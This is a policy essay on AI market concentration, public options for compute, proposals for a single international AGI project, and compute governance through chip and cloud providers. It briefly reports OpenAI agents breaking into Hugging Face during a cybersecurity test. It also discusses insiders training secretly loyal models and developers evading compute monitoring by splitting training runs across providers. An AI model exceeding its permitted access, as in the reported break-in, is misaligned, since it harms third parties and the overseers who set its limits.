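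By October, both companies had dropped the switching fees and connected their data centers to those of rivals, starting with Google. The agency still wanted them to make it easier to manage logins across clouds and to move whole systems, according to *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more to ease cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). The agency will report again in spring 2027 and has not ruled out a formal cloud investigation.

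The British inquiry also found that Microsoft charged Amazon and Google much higher wholesale prices for some of its business software than it charged customers on its own cloud. This is better evidence of self-preferencing than the reports about AI companies that Narechania and Sitaraman cite, though it concerns ordinary business software. In March the CMA saw no material progress on the problem. In October it proposed strategic market status for Microsoft's business software, which would let it impose binding rules, and it expects to decide by February 2027. Microsoft disputes the agency's view and says its products are open.

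### Catching violations

Advocates of separation point out that favoritism is hard to prove, but some of the duties are much easier to check than others. A switching fee appears on the invoice, and customers can compare their bills with published prices. Slow repairs and late deliveries are harder for a single developer to judge.

A regulator with records for all customers could often spot favoritism that a single developer would miss. Suppose repairs take four hours on average for a cloud company's own model team and five for outside developers, and individual repair times typically vary by about five hours. A developer with 20 repairs would not notice the difference, because chance can easily shift its average by an hour. With 1,000 repairs in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap of even half an hour, so a one-hour gap would be strong evidence of favoritism.

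The company might have an innocent explanation, such as that its own team uses newer machines. A regulator could test for that by comparing similar machines, or prevent much of the favoritism by requiring the in-house team to order capacity and repairs through the same system as everyone else. The records would also show who was renting enough chips for a very large training run, information needed for compute governance.

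Regulators have caught unequal treatment before, when the telephone regulators fined Verizon and the British agency found Microsoft's price gap. But the British inquiry took almost 22 months, and more than a year later, Microsoft still faces no binding order on those prices. An AI developer can lose its market in that time. A law for compute could shorten the wait by requiring the provider to justify any gap in price or service within weeks, so that the regulator would not have to prove intent.

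## The case for a public option in compute and models

Separation and utility rules would leave AI computing in private hands. A public option would add a government supplier and let customers choose between it and the private ones. Sitaraman developed the idea with fellow law professor Anne Alstott in their 2019 book *The Public Option*. They define a public option as a government program that offers an important service at a reasonable cost and coexists with private suppliers (quoted in Kahn 2026, *The Public Options Tool Kit*). Public schools and libraries are examples. Advocates call the AI version public AI, meaning compute, data or models that public bodies fund, run and govern for public use.

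Alstott and Sitaraman recommend public options only under three conditions, according to a review of their book for Economics21 by Chris Pope of the Manhattan Institute. People must need the service for equality or liberty, the market must work badly, and citizens must be able to hold officials to account for price and quality. The market condition is easy to meet in AI, where a few companies dominate chips and clouds. Large amounts of compute are harder to describe as a basic need, so the case for a public option in AI rests mainly on the market's failings.

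### What a public supplier does to private prices

Suppose cloud companies charge $5 for an hour on a chip that costs $3 to provide. If a public cloud sells the same hour to anyone for $3, the companies have to cut their prices or lose customers. Kang (2023) notes in *The Public Option and Optimal Redistribution* that advocates claim this downward pressure on prices as one of the main benefits of a public option. A developer turned away by a private cloud could also use the public one, even if no law required private clouds to serve everyone.

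A government that ran its own cloud would also learn what computing costs, and could use that as a yardstick for private prices. Rosalind Dixon and Richard Holden, reviewing the book for Jotwell, trace this argument to a 1932 speech in which Franklin Roosevelt defended public electric power. The knowledge would help a regulator who has to estimate how long chips will stay useful before setting a price. Officials could check a company's figures against repair records and electricity bills from the government's own data centers.

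A public cloud would reveal less about chip prices, because it would buy the same Nvidia processors as everyone else. About $22,500 of a top chip's price is Nvidia's margin, which public and private clouds would both pay.

A free public option can raise private prices if it is too small. Mekonnen (2025), in *Luck Out or Outpay?*, shows this with an example that translates easily to compute. One cloud company has 100 possible customers, who each want one unit. The unit is worth $1 to 25 of them, $4 to 50 and $11 to the other 25. The company earns most by charging $4 and serving the 75 customers who will pay it.

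Now the government gives away 25 units by lottery, and each customer must choose between the lottery and the company. Customers who pay $4 for something worth $4 to them gain nothing, so they enter the lottery along with the poorest group, and each entrant has a one-in-three chance. The company could cut its price to win some of them back, but it earns more by charging $7.33 and selling only to the 25 keenest customers, who will pay that much for certainty. Customers as a group end up slightly worse off than without the public option.

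The effect weakens when several private firms compete, as the large cloud providers do, so the example is more a warning about design than a forecast. But public research programs often do give compute away and ration it. To lower private prices, a government would have to sell compute to anyone who wanted to buy it and own enough machines to meet that demand.

It would also have to decide how much to subsidize the service, a question that Dixon and Holden think the book largely skips. Many of the people who most need a public option may be unable to afford it without a subsidy, but a large subsidy costs taxpayers more and prevents private firms from competing on equal terms. A heavily subsidized public cloud would probably hurt small cloud companies before it hurt Amazon, because the customers a small company can hope to win are researchers and startups looking for cheap chips.

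### What advocates want public AI for

*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024), a paper from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, which Sitaraman directs, argues that companies neglect unprofitable work. Technology companies have spent billions of dollars choosing which videos and advertisements people see, and far less on improving veterans' benefits. Safety research has the same problem, because a company that makes AI safer pays the whole cost while everyone shares the benefit. Sitaraman and Pascal want the government to own enough computing power for public employees and independent researchers to build frontier models (the most capable of their time) and test them for dangers.

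Some supporters of a public option would also prefer that public employees in a classified facility be the first to encounter a dangerous new capability, rather than a company under pressure to release a product. This would require government models at least as advanced as the companies', and building them would make the government one more developer that could make a dangerous mistake.

Auditors also need independence from the companies whose models they test. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) points out that a company can monitor outside testers and cut off their access. Testers often cannot confirm that they have the same version of the model as the public. Tan, who belongs to the Public AI Network, and his coauthors want governments to make auditor access a condition of public funding. They also want the organization that runs the machines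 to be separate from the one under evaluation.

Public compute would solve only part of this problem. An auditor with 10,000 government chips still could not examine the internal workings of a GPT or Claude model unless the developer agreed or a law required it. But anyone with enough computing power can study open-weight models, and the National Deep Inference Fabric, a shared American research service, already gives scientists access to their internal workings.

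Advocates also argue that governments should not depend on a few companies for compute and models. Sitaraman and Pascal cite Elon Musk's control over Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine used in its war with Russia. A contractor without competitors can raise its prices, and its leaders could withhold service over a political disagreement. A commentary in Fortune (2026) suggests that the government lead the development of defense models or commission open-weight ones. *European Public AI* (Tarkowski and Sieker, 2026) raises a similar concern about Europe's reliance on foreign firms. A government with a public cloud would no longer need Amazon and Microsoft, but it would still need chips from Nvidia and TSMC.

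The last argument is democratic control. Sitaraman and Pascal expect Congress, courts and the press to oversee public AI more closely than private AI. But Kahn, who favors public options, warns that a corrupt administration can abuse them between elections, so they need safeguards that outlast any one government. Sitaraman and Pascal acknowledge that the US government has spied on civil rights leaders and collected data in bulk, and want strict privacy rules and independent oversight for public AI.

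Narechania and Sitaraman suggest a cooperative research cloud that universities, nonprofits and the government would own and run together. Shared ownership might protect a public option better than federal ownership would, because a president could redirect a federal agency more easily than a cooperative.

### Own, rent or build the whole stack

A government can buy computers, give researchers vouchers for private cloud services, or build a full public stack with its own data and models.

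| Design | Who owns the machines | Whose models run on them | What the government still buys from companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public machines | Government or universities | Researchers' own and open-weight models | Chips and other equipment |
| Vouchers | Private clouds | Any that the cloud allows | All of the computing |
| Full public stack | Government or public institutions | Publicly built models | Chips and other equipment |

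Renting computing power is the fastest way for a government to start a public option. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025), a survey of nine governments, describes how a government can acquire computing through contracts without waiting years to build its own. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource relied mainly on donations from companies instead.

Owning chips is cheaper than renting them if they stay busy. In the earlier rate-setting example, a chip cost $50,000 to install, including its share of the data center, and $5,000 a year to run. With interest at 4 percent, owning it for five years costs about $81,000. At $4 an hour, the same money would rent a chip for about 20,000 hours, or 46 percent of the five years. A government that expects to use its chips more than that should buy them. If the chips become obsolete after three years, the break-even point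 rises to 66 percent. It would be even higher if rental prices fell as the chips aged.

Research machines with a long waiting list would pass either test, but a laboratory that needs 5,000 chips for two weeks a year should rent them. A waiting list makes public machines economical, but it also lets private clouds charge more to customers who cannot wait, so the goal of saving money conflicts with the goal of lowering private prices.

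Advocates of a full public stack want governments to build models as well. Sitaraman and Pascal propose public data centers, public datasets, models trained on public machines and many more technical staff in government. The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung commissioned a European plan, the *White Paper on Public AI* by Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues. The white paper recommends public compute with guaranteed access for open projects, shared datasets with safeguards against misuse, and support for fully open-source models. Tarkowski and Sieker now want the EU to support a family of such models as a common base for applications in the public interest.

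Tan and colleagues stress that publishing a model is not enough to make it a public service. Someone also has to run it on expensive machines, adapt it to particular tasks and keep improving it. The nonprofit Public AI Inference Utility does some of this for Apertus, a Swiss public model, on donated compute. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends public computing centers for running and adapting open models, with priority for uses in the public interest.

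### Do vouchers subsidize the dominant firms?

Critics of vouchers say the money ends up with the companies whose power public AI is meant to reduce. That is especially likely when chips are scarce. Suppose cloud companies have 100 million chip-hours to rent this year at $4 each and cannot get more chips. The government gives researchers $40 million in vouchers. Researchers can get only the hours that other customers give up, so the price rises, say to $4.20. The researchers get about 9.5 million hours, and the cloud companies collect $20 million more for the same machines, an extra profit equal to half the program's budget.

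Alstott and Sitaraman argue that housing vouchers can push up rents when nobody builds more homes. Government purchases of machines during a shortage have a similar effect, because they push up the price of chips and memory, and the extra money goes to Nvidia and the memory makers. Joel Dodge, in a paper for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, proposes creating a public cloud through the Defense Production Act, which can move government orders ahead of private ones. That might get the government its chips sooner, but other customers would have to wait longer.

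The objection is more persuasive when it concerns dependence. Sitaraman and Parek argue that outsourcing strengthens the dominant firms and leaves officials with too little expertise to negotiate good contracts. Researchers who build on one company's cloud may also find it hard to leave when their vouchers run out. For these reasons, Narechania and Sitaraman want the National AI Research Resource to be a true public option instead of a contract with the large cloud companies.

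Pope defends vouchers because they let people choose their supplier. In his view, publicly run services tend to serve the groups that lobby hardest, often their own employees, and politicians struggle to close them when needs change. He was writing about schools and health care, but a government data center full of aging chips could also be hard to close. Alstott and Sitaraman accept vouchers for some purposes, such as food stamps. Food stamps work in a market where many grocers compete, but the cloud market lacks that competition. A government could avoid entrenching the largest clouds by restricting compute vouchers to smaller ones, but prices could still rise.

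### Keeping pace with private spending

Glenn Lockwood, an AI infrastructure engineer who has worked in government supercomputing, thinks the full public stack is unrealistic. In *A critique of the call for public AI* (Lockwood, 2024), he objects most to Sitaraman and Pascal's hope of hiring "more affordable mission-driven staff". AI experts can earn far more in industry, and he doubts that pay alone would keep them in government. He also thinks the government would waste most of its money duplicating data centers that companies already have. The national laboratories run powerful supercomputers with the help of private contractors, and he sees no reason to abandon that arrangement.

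The budgets also differ greatly. The Biden administration requested $455 million for an Energy Department AI program that Sitaraman and Pascal call a step in the right direction. Even if all of that money went to chips, at an installed cost of $50,000 each, it would buy about 9,000. A training run of 10^26 operations would need more than three times as many H100s running for three months.

Sitaraman and Pascal reply that the government has done harder things, including the Manhattan Project, the Apollo program and Operation Warp Speed, which accelerated Covid vaccines. But Warp Speed paid private drug companies to develop and make the vaccines, so it supports Lockwood's preference for partnerships at least as well as it supports Sitaraman and Pascal's preference for public provision. Tan and colleagues suggest that governments could start funding a public option with the money they already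 spend on private AI products.

Advocates also say that public AI can complement private AI by serving uses the market neglects, and some evidence supports this. European researchers have used public computing grants to train models for smaller languages, including GPT-SW3 for Swedish and other Nordic languages. The nonprofit LAION used public supercomputers to build CLAP, a model that connects sound and text. As of January 2026, people and programs were downloading CLAP 14 million times a month, compared with 6 million for one of Meta's popular small language models, according to Tan and colleagues. But they report that European countries divided their limited public compute among so many language projects that none had enough to build a frontier model.

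A public option that serves neglected uses is much more achievable than one that matches private spending, but it would not deliver some of what advocates promise. Its cloud would be too small to lower Amazon's prices, and a government laboratory with older models would not be the first to discover new dangers. This smaller public option would also fall short of the columnist Ezra Klein's 2026 proposal for a government-developed model that would compete with private ones, which the Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* (2026) opposes. A small budget limits independent auditing least, because testing a finished model usually takes far less computing than training one.

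## The case for one public or international developer of frontier AI

Some people who worry about the most advanced AI systems want a single publicly owned and governed project to train the most capable models, and want everyone else to be stopped from doing so. This differs from a public option, which would add one more supplier of AI.

Advocates of a single developer have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, defines as AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. If progress is fast enough at that point, the first project to build AGI could determine what happens next for the whole world, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*. People who accept this don't want the first AGI to come from a company racing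 its competitors, and they see little benefit in helping more companies join the race.

### CERN and MAGIC

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has a single site and had 22 participating countries as of 2021, according to *A survey of the European Union's artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2021). A "CERN for AI" could similarly let countries share the cost of a computing cluster too expensive for one country alone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that such a center could either provide compute to any large research project or train frontier models itself.

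A center that lends out compute is a public option backed by several governments. After OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the mathematician Koukoulopoulos (2026) urged scientists, in *A CERN for AI-assisted science?*, to build an institutional response to AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a center that would do only safety research and would get access to models through agreements with their developers. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results, so its name suits these open versions better than a frontier project, which would have to keep its models secret.

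The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, is the strictest design. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes that only the consortium could train models above a compute threshold, with a suggested threshold of 10^24 operations. Member countries would order cloud providers to prevent anyone else from exceeding it. *Taking control* (2023) adds closed facilities, an isolated network, security clearances and a global cap on compute.

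That threshold is now very low. A thousand H100s could perform 10^24 operations in about a month, and renting them at $4 an hour each would cost about $2.8 million. The ban would therefore apply to many startups and university groups as well as the leading developers.

### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought prefers a project modeled on Intelsat, which built the first global communications satellite system. Its *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the US could have built the system alone but chose to work with partners, partly to win over developing countries during the Cold War and partly to prevent an AT&T monopoly. In 1964 the US signed an interim agreement with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested capital, paid for the service and shared the returns. COMSAT, a private company created by Congress, ran the system and hired other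 companies to build the satellites.

The US started with about 60 percent of the votes, but important decisions also needed the support of members holding another 12.5 percent. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement, which let Canada, Australia and Japan overcome a block by European members.

Under the 2026 proposal, the project would have nine founders: the US, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip supply. The US would invest in return for 52 percent of the equity, and the other founders would get 15 percent between them. All countries that follow the rules would share another 10 percent, and other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. The project would hire one or more existing developers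 to build its models. Members would ban training runs above 10^27 operations unless the project approved them.

Only countries would vote, in proportion to their equity, so the US could decide most questions alone. Deploying a model or publishing its weights (the trained parameters) would take two-thirds of the votes and the consent of six of the nine founders. The founders' consent is the more important safeguard, because if companies bought the entire 23 percent, the US would hold 52 of the 77 percentage points of equity that carry votes, or 68 percent, which is more than two-thirds. Forethought's draft treaty requires only the two-thirds vote, so it might let the US decide everything alone.

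### Public stakes and nationalization

The most prominent US proposals for public ownership concern existing companies. On June 18, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would give the public half the stock of the largest AI companies. The bill would cover companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the voting shares to block harmful decisions.

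The bill also requires "structural separation", but only between a company's AI business and its other businesses. A company could apparently keep its AI cloud and its models together, which would leave in place the conflict of interest that worries antimonopoly advocates.

Bernie Sanders's Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give every American more than $1,000. The payments would total $350 billion a year. The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders acknowledges that many AI companies are not profitable.

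MoveOn's *Tell Congress* petition supports the bill, and *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends public stakes more generally. Roll Call considers the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. But President Trump also likes the idea of a public stake in AI companies, and his administration has already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI has discussed giving the government 5 percent, according to Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). That stake would be worth $42.5 billion at a valuation of $850 billion, but would give the government little control. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls for full public ownership on the grounds that AI is a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold.

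| Design | Who would control it | Could others still train frontier models? |
|---|---|---|
| CERN for frontier AI | Member governments | Yes, unless governments also banned it |
| MAGIC | Member governments | No |
| Intelsat for AGI | Shareholding governments, led by the US | Only with the project's approval |
| Sanders bill | Private shareholders and a federal commission | Yes |

Public stakes would leave several developers in place but could still soften the competition between them, because a fund that owned half of every company would gain little when one took customers from another. *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies* (Kimball, 2026) objects that the stakes would also give the government an incentive never to let the companies fail. The bill bars the fund from bailing them out, though Congress could find the money elsewhere. The worse problem for safety is that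 a government sending voters $1,000 a year from AI profits would find it hard to stop a profitable but dangerous model.

### Why one project might be safer

A company that pauses to study a dangerous model may lose its lead. If it is two months ahead of its closest American rival and nine months ahead of China, it can pause for two months before losing its lead, while a project that had absorbed the American companies could pause for nine. Forethought thinks even a few months could be hugely valuable once AI starts to speed up AI research. It proposes lengthening the lead by funding training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. That would bring AGI sooner, which Forethought accepts in exchange for more control over when to stop.

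A single project might also be easier to protect from theft. If five developers each had a 10 percent chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one theft would be 41 percent. Even if a single project attracted more attacks and its risk doubled to 20 percent, a theft would still be less likely than with five developers.

Forethought's own earlier research note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), questions this argument. A very large project might have as many staff and buildings to protect as several companies, and spies might attack it sooner and harder. Governments could also help several companies improve their security, or require them to. The note still concludes that centralizing would be more likely to protect models from less capable thieves than from China.

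Supporters also want the founding agreement to require that benefits be shared. Under the Intelsat plan, countries that obeyed the training limit would receive cheap access to models, a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and part of the 10 percent equity pool. If the project made a profit of $100 billion and nearly every country qualified, the pool would pay only about $1.20 per person worldwide, while the US share would be about $150 per American. Much larger profits would raise these amounts, but access to the models would probably matter more than the money for most of the world.

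### A monopoly in government hands

The 2024 note concludes, with much uncertainty, that one Western project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. Few people outside the project would know enough to expose wrongdoing. Someone inside could more easily train a model to be secretly loyal to them. The project would also work closely with the government meant to check it. *AI centralization and the One Ring* compares such a project to Tolkien's ring, which corrupts whoever holds it, and suggests that having several projects would reduce the danger.

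Supporters of the Intelsat plan reply that several governments would watch one another. Half the computing power would be outside the US, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centers. If the technology allows it, the project would encrypt its model weights and divide them among the founding countries, so that unlocking them would require the consent of six. The models would also be required not to be loyal to any single person or country.

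These safeguards are better than a promise, but they are weakest against the most important threat, seizure by the American government. A model has to be in usable form on the chips while it runs, and half of the chips would be on American soil, where the government could seize the building and disable the switch. The allies could retaliate, for example, the Netherlands could withhold ASML's lithography machines, but that would delay the next generation of chips and leave the existing ones running.

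Intelsat's history is somewhat reassuring, because the US agreed in 1964 to renegotiate the deal later, and from 1973 its vote was capped at 40 percent. The AGI treaty would also be temporary, with a permanent agreement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But a country that controlled AGI might no longer need its partners by then, whereas the US still needed other countries' consent to ground stations for its satellites.

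The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control of AI more broadly, and notes that earlier revolutions in communications technology produced similar demands for central management. That history is a reason to be suspicious of such demands, but the earlier technologies posed no risk of escaping their makers' control.

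### How rival states might respond

If the West merged its projects, China might merge its own and try harder to steal the Western models. In the earlier example, even if China cut its nine-month gap to four months, the single project could still pause for twice as long as the leading company could before. But leaders who had created the project to beat China might refuse to pause. According to the 2024 note, the race with China is likely to intensify, partly for this reason.

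The 2026 plan is meant to make joining or complying more attractive than racing. It invites China to join as a non-founding member and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. As a result, Taiwan, the home of TSMC, would not have a founder's say. Countries that broke the training limit would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

In 1971 the Soviet Union responded to Intelsat by launching Intersputnik, which remained small. But the Soviet Union could tolerate an American lead in television broadcasts more easily than China could tolerate one in a technology that might decide a war. The US and nine partners recently signed a declaration on technology and supply chains under the Pax Silica initiative, which commits its members to far less than an AGI project would. Even this drew a hostile response from the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology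 Daily, in *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

American politics is another obstacle. In October 2026, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Comparing AI with the atomic bomb may also make cooperation harder. Gibbons argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

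### Talent and chips

A new government laboratory would have as much trouble matching industry pay as a public option would. The Intelsat plan largely avoids this by hiring the AI companies. Forethought also thinks some researchers would rather work for an international project than for one government. But a contractor with the only license to build frontier models would be very hard to replace, because its competitors' teams would have moved to other work. Splitting the contract between two companies would preserve an alternative but would reduce the secrecy and unity that justify the project.

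The Sanders bill would leave staff at their current companies. But it would halve existing shareholders' stakes, including those of employees paid partly in stock, and some of those employees might quit.

Getting enough chips depends mainly on how much money and priority governments give the project. Forethought suggests that governments could promise to buy large numbers of chips years ahead, build power plants and waive planning rules. It also projects that the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. America's 52 percent share of that cost would be $520 billion, more than a thousand times what the Biden administration requested for its Energy Department AI program. Private investors could pay for some of the project, but only by buying non-voting shares.

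### Wider access or a public monopoly

Public AI can mean giving more people the means to build models or letting only one public body build the most powerful ones. The compute threshold largely determines whether a country can do both. A university with 5,000 H100s from a public program would reach MAGIC's limit of 10^24 operations in about six days. It would need almost 16 years to reach the Intelsat plan's limit of 10^27, so ordinary public research could continue under that plan. But as algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same capabilities. The project would have to lower its threshold, and at some point the limit would restrict public research too.

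The two approaches differ more sharply on publishing models. Many advocates of public AI want fully open models, but a single developer would rarely, if ever, publish its weights, because publishing them would mean losing control of the model. Governments have so far shown more interest in wider access. In October 2026 the US and 16 other countries endorsed the Kyoto Vision, which aims to expand researchers' access to advanced computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026).

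A single project could still let many people use its models. The 2024 note suggests that companies could adapt the models and compete to sell access to them, while the project kept the weights. The project would resemble a utility with a nondiscrimination duty. Application companies would depend on that duty because they would have no other supplier of frontier models, but the governments enforcing it would also own the monopoly.

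## The case for governing AI through a few chip and cloud companies

A government that wants to limit training runs, as the MAGIC and Intelsat plans would, first has to find them. Many AI safety researchers think the best way is to monitor the hardware. Girish Sastry (then at OpenAI), Lennart Heim (Centre for the Governance of AI) and 17 colleagues set out this view in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

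### Why compute is easier to control than data or ideas

Building a model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Sastry and colleagues think compute is the easiest of these for governments to control. Large training runs need thousands of chips, housed in data centers that can cover several football fields. Satellites can spot most of these buildings, but can't show what the machines inside are doing. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, while anyone can copy a published algorithm. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Officials can also count chips and look up their speed, and only a few companies can make such chips.

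| Input | Detectable | Excludable | Quantifiable | Concentrated supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Talent | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

These ratings are judgments by the researchers, who rate a finished model as hard to detect because it is a file that people can copy and run on far fewer chips than were needed to train it. They therefore want oversight to begin during development.

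A model can also do harm before its release. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a cybersecurity test. The evaluation group METR investigated the incident the following month.

### Seeing, allocating and enforcing

Governments can use compute to see who is building advanced AI. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 told companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and any computing cluster that could perform 10^20 operations a second, which takes about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Sastry and colleagues also discuss an international registry of every AI chip transfer, so that a regulator would notice if an unknown company had collected 30,000 chips.

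Allocation means influencing who gets compute and when. Export controls deny chips to rival countries, and public research programs supply compute to scientists. A government could also give extra compute to people building defenses against cyberattacks, so the defenses are ready before the attackers' tools are.

The most ambitious version is a "compute reserve", which would buy most or all of the leading chips and release them at a chosen pace. If its managers thought AI was advancing too quickly, they might fill only half of every order and hold back the rest for at least six months. A reserve would control the supply of chips more completely than Nvidia does, and Sastry and colleagues admit that it would probably raise prices and might give its managers too much power.

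A regulator could enforce rules by periodically renewing a digital license on each chip. The chip would slow down or stop if its license expired. A large training run could also require digital signatures from several parties, such as a regulator and an independent auditor, much as some nuclear weapons need more than one person to unlock them. These ideas are speculative, and hackers could attack a remote off switch. But a cloud provider can already cut off a customer without new hardware.

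### What cloud providers could do

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers act as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. It compares this role to that of banks, which verify customers' identities and help stop illegal payments.

Suppose a startup rents 30,000 H100s for three months. The cloud provider would protect the machines and the trained model from theft, and record who rented the chips and how much computation they used. The provider would also verify the startup's identity and check whether the run had passed a legal reporting threshold. If the law required a license and the startup had none, the provider would refuse to continue.

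Providers already have much of the information needed to find large training runs because they bill customers for chip time. They can often distinguish training from serving users, since a cluster that answers users' requests has constant internet traffic, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored nearby. But without access to a customer's code and data, a provider cannot tell what the model is learning from or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove such facts without revealing their code or data. For now, someone other than the provider has to judge whether the model is dangerous.

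A developer might try to evade detection by splitting its work among several providers. If five providers each hosted a fifth of a 10^26-operation run, each would record only 2×10^25 operations, so a regulator would have to combine their records. Developers could also move to countries without such rules, which is why Heim and colleagues consider international adoption essential.

Some developers train models in their own data centers or depend on close partners. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to cover a company's internal use of compute, but then Google's cloud business would have to report on Google's Gemini team and perhaps shut down its work. Sastry and colleagues worry that cloud companies would grant too much access because they profit from it, and want regulators to make those decisions. The temptation to grant too much access is greater when the customer belongs to the same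 company. Separating cloud companies from model developers would therefore help this form of oversight, although an independent provider might still hesitate to report a customer worth billions of dollars a year.

### Concentration as a tool and a danger

Supporters of compute governance do not generally defend monopoly. In *Compute and Antitrust* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Haydn Belfield, who later worked on the paper with Sastry and Heim, and Shin-Shin Hua argued that competition authorities had paid too little attention to compute. They thought compute suited antitrust enforcement for much the same reasons it suits safety regulation. An authority can measure a company's chips more easily than the value of its staff or data, and it can order the company to sell a data center or give rivals access to it. Researchers, by contrast, could quit if an authority tried to transfer them to a competitor,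 and making a company share its data might violate users' privacy.

Belfield and Hua also warned that safety agreements could harm competition. Chipmakers might agree to build security features into AI chips, which could help governments enforce safety rules. But if only established companies could meet the agreed standard, it would keep newcomers out.

Sastry and colleagues list concentrated power among the main risks of their own proposals. Companies might persuade regulators to protect them from competitors, and officials might use control over compute to suppress dissent. To reduce these risks, the researchers would limit the rules to industrial AI computing. They estimate that data center AI chips were less than 1 percent of all high-end chips made in 2022. They also recommend court review, whistleblower protections and legal limits on what regulators may ask for. They suggest that governments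 may need to narrow the gap in compute between the AI industry and everyone else, which is one of the aims of public AI.

Having few chipmakers helps this kind of oversight, because nobody could easily build a secret factory for advanced processors. Concentration matters less for cloud companies. Banking regulators enforce customer identity checks at thousands of banks, so a regulator could probably supervise twenty large clouds instead of three if all of them had to keep compatible records. A single large provider outside the regulator's jurisdiction would be a bigger problem than several new ones inside it.

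Heim and colleagues expect their rules to have a limited effect on competition, because the rules would apply only to providers with large AI clusters and to customers whose computing jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more. Small companies would stay exempt only while the legal thresholds remained high.

### Training-compute thresholds in law

A training-compute threshold is a number of training operations above which extra legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Developers can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, when there is no finished model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), by Heim and Leonie Koessler, treats a threshold as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination.

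| Rule | Threshold in operations | Main duties above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the government about training and share safety test results |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect against theft |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Report serious safety incidents; the largest developers must also publish safety plans |

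The executive order's lower threshold for biological models shows a limit of governing AI through chip and cloud companies. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train. A specialized model that could help someone design a pathogen might need just as few.

Under the EU law, a model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", though its developer can contest this. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence that officials can check, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. New York and Illinois have adopted similar approaches.

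Laws with training thresholds don't count inference, the computing a model uses after training, as *Beyond Training* (2026) points out. A model may solve harder problems if its operator lets it reason for longer, which adds nothing to the training total. Developers can also fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further for a particular purpose. This typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

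### What efficiency gains do to a threshold

The main weakness of fixed thresholds is that developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports other estimates ranging from threefold to sixtyfold.

Suppose training a dangerous model today takes 10^26 operations, which is about what 30,000 H100s can do in a little over three months. The table shows how many H100s it would take to train an equally capable model in the same time if efficiency kept improving at each of these rates.

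| Years from now | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 500 |
| 2 | 3,300 | 830 | 8 |
| 3 | 1,100 | 140 | Fewer than 1 |

At $4 an hour per chip, the first run would cost about $280 million. After three years of sixfold annual gains, the cost would be about $1.3 million, which many companies and some criminal groups could afford. Faster chips would further reduce the number of machines needed.

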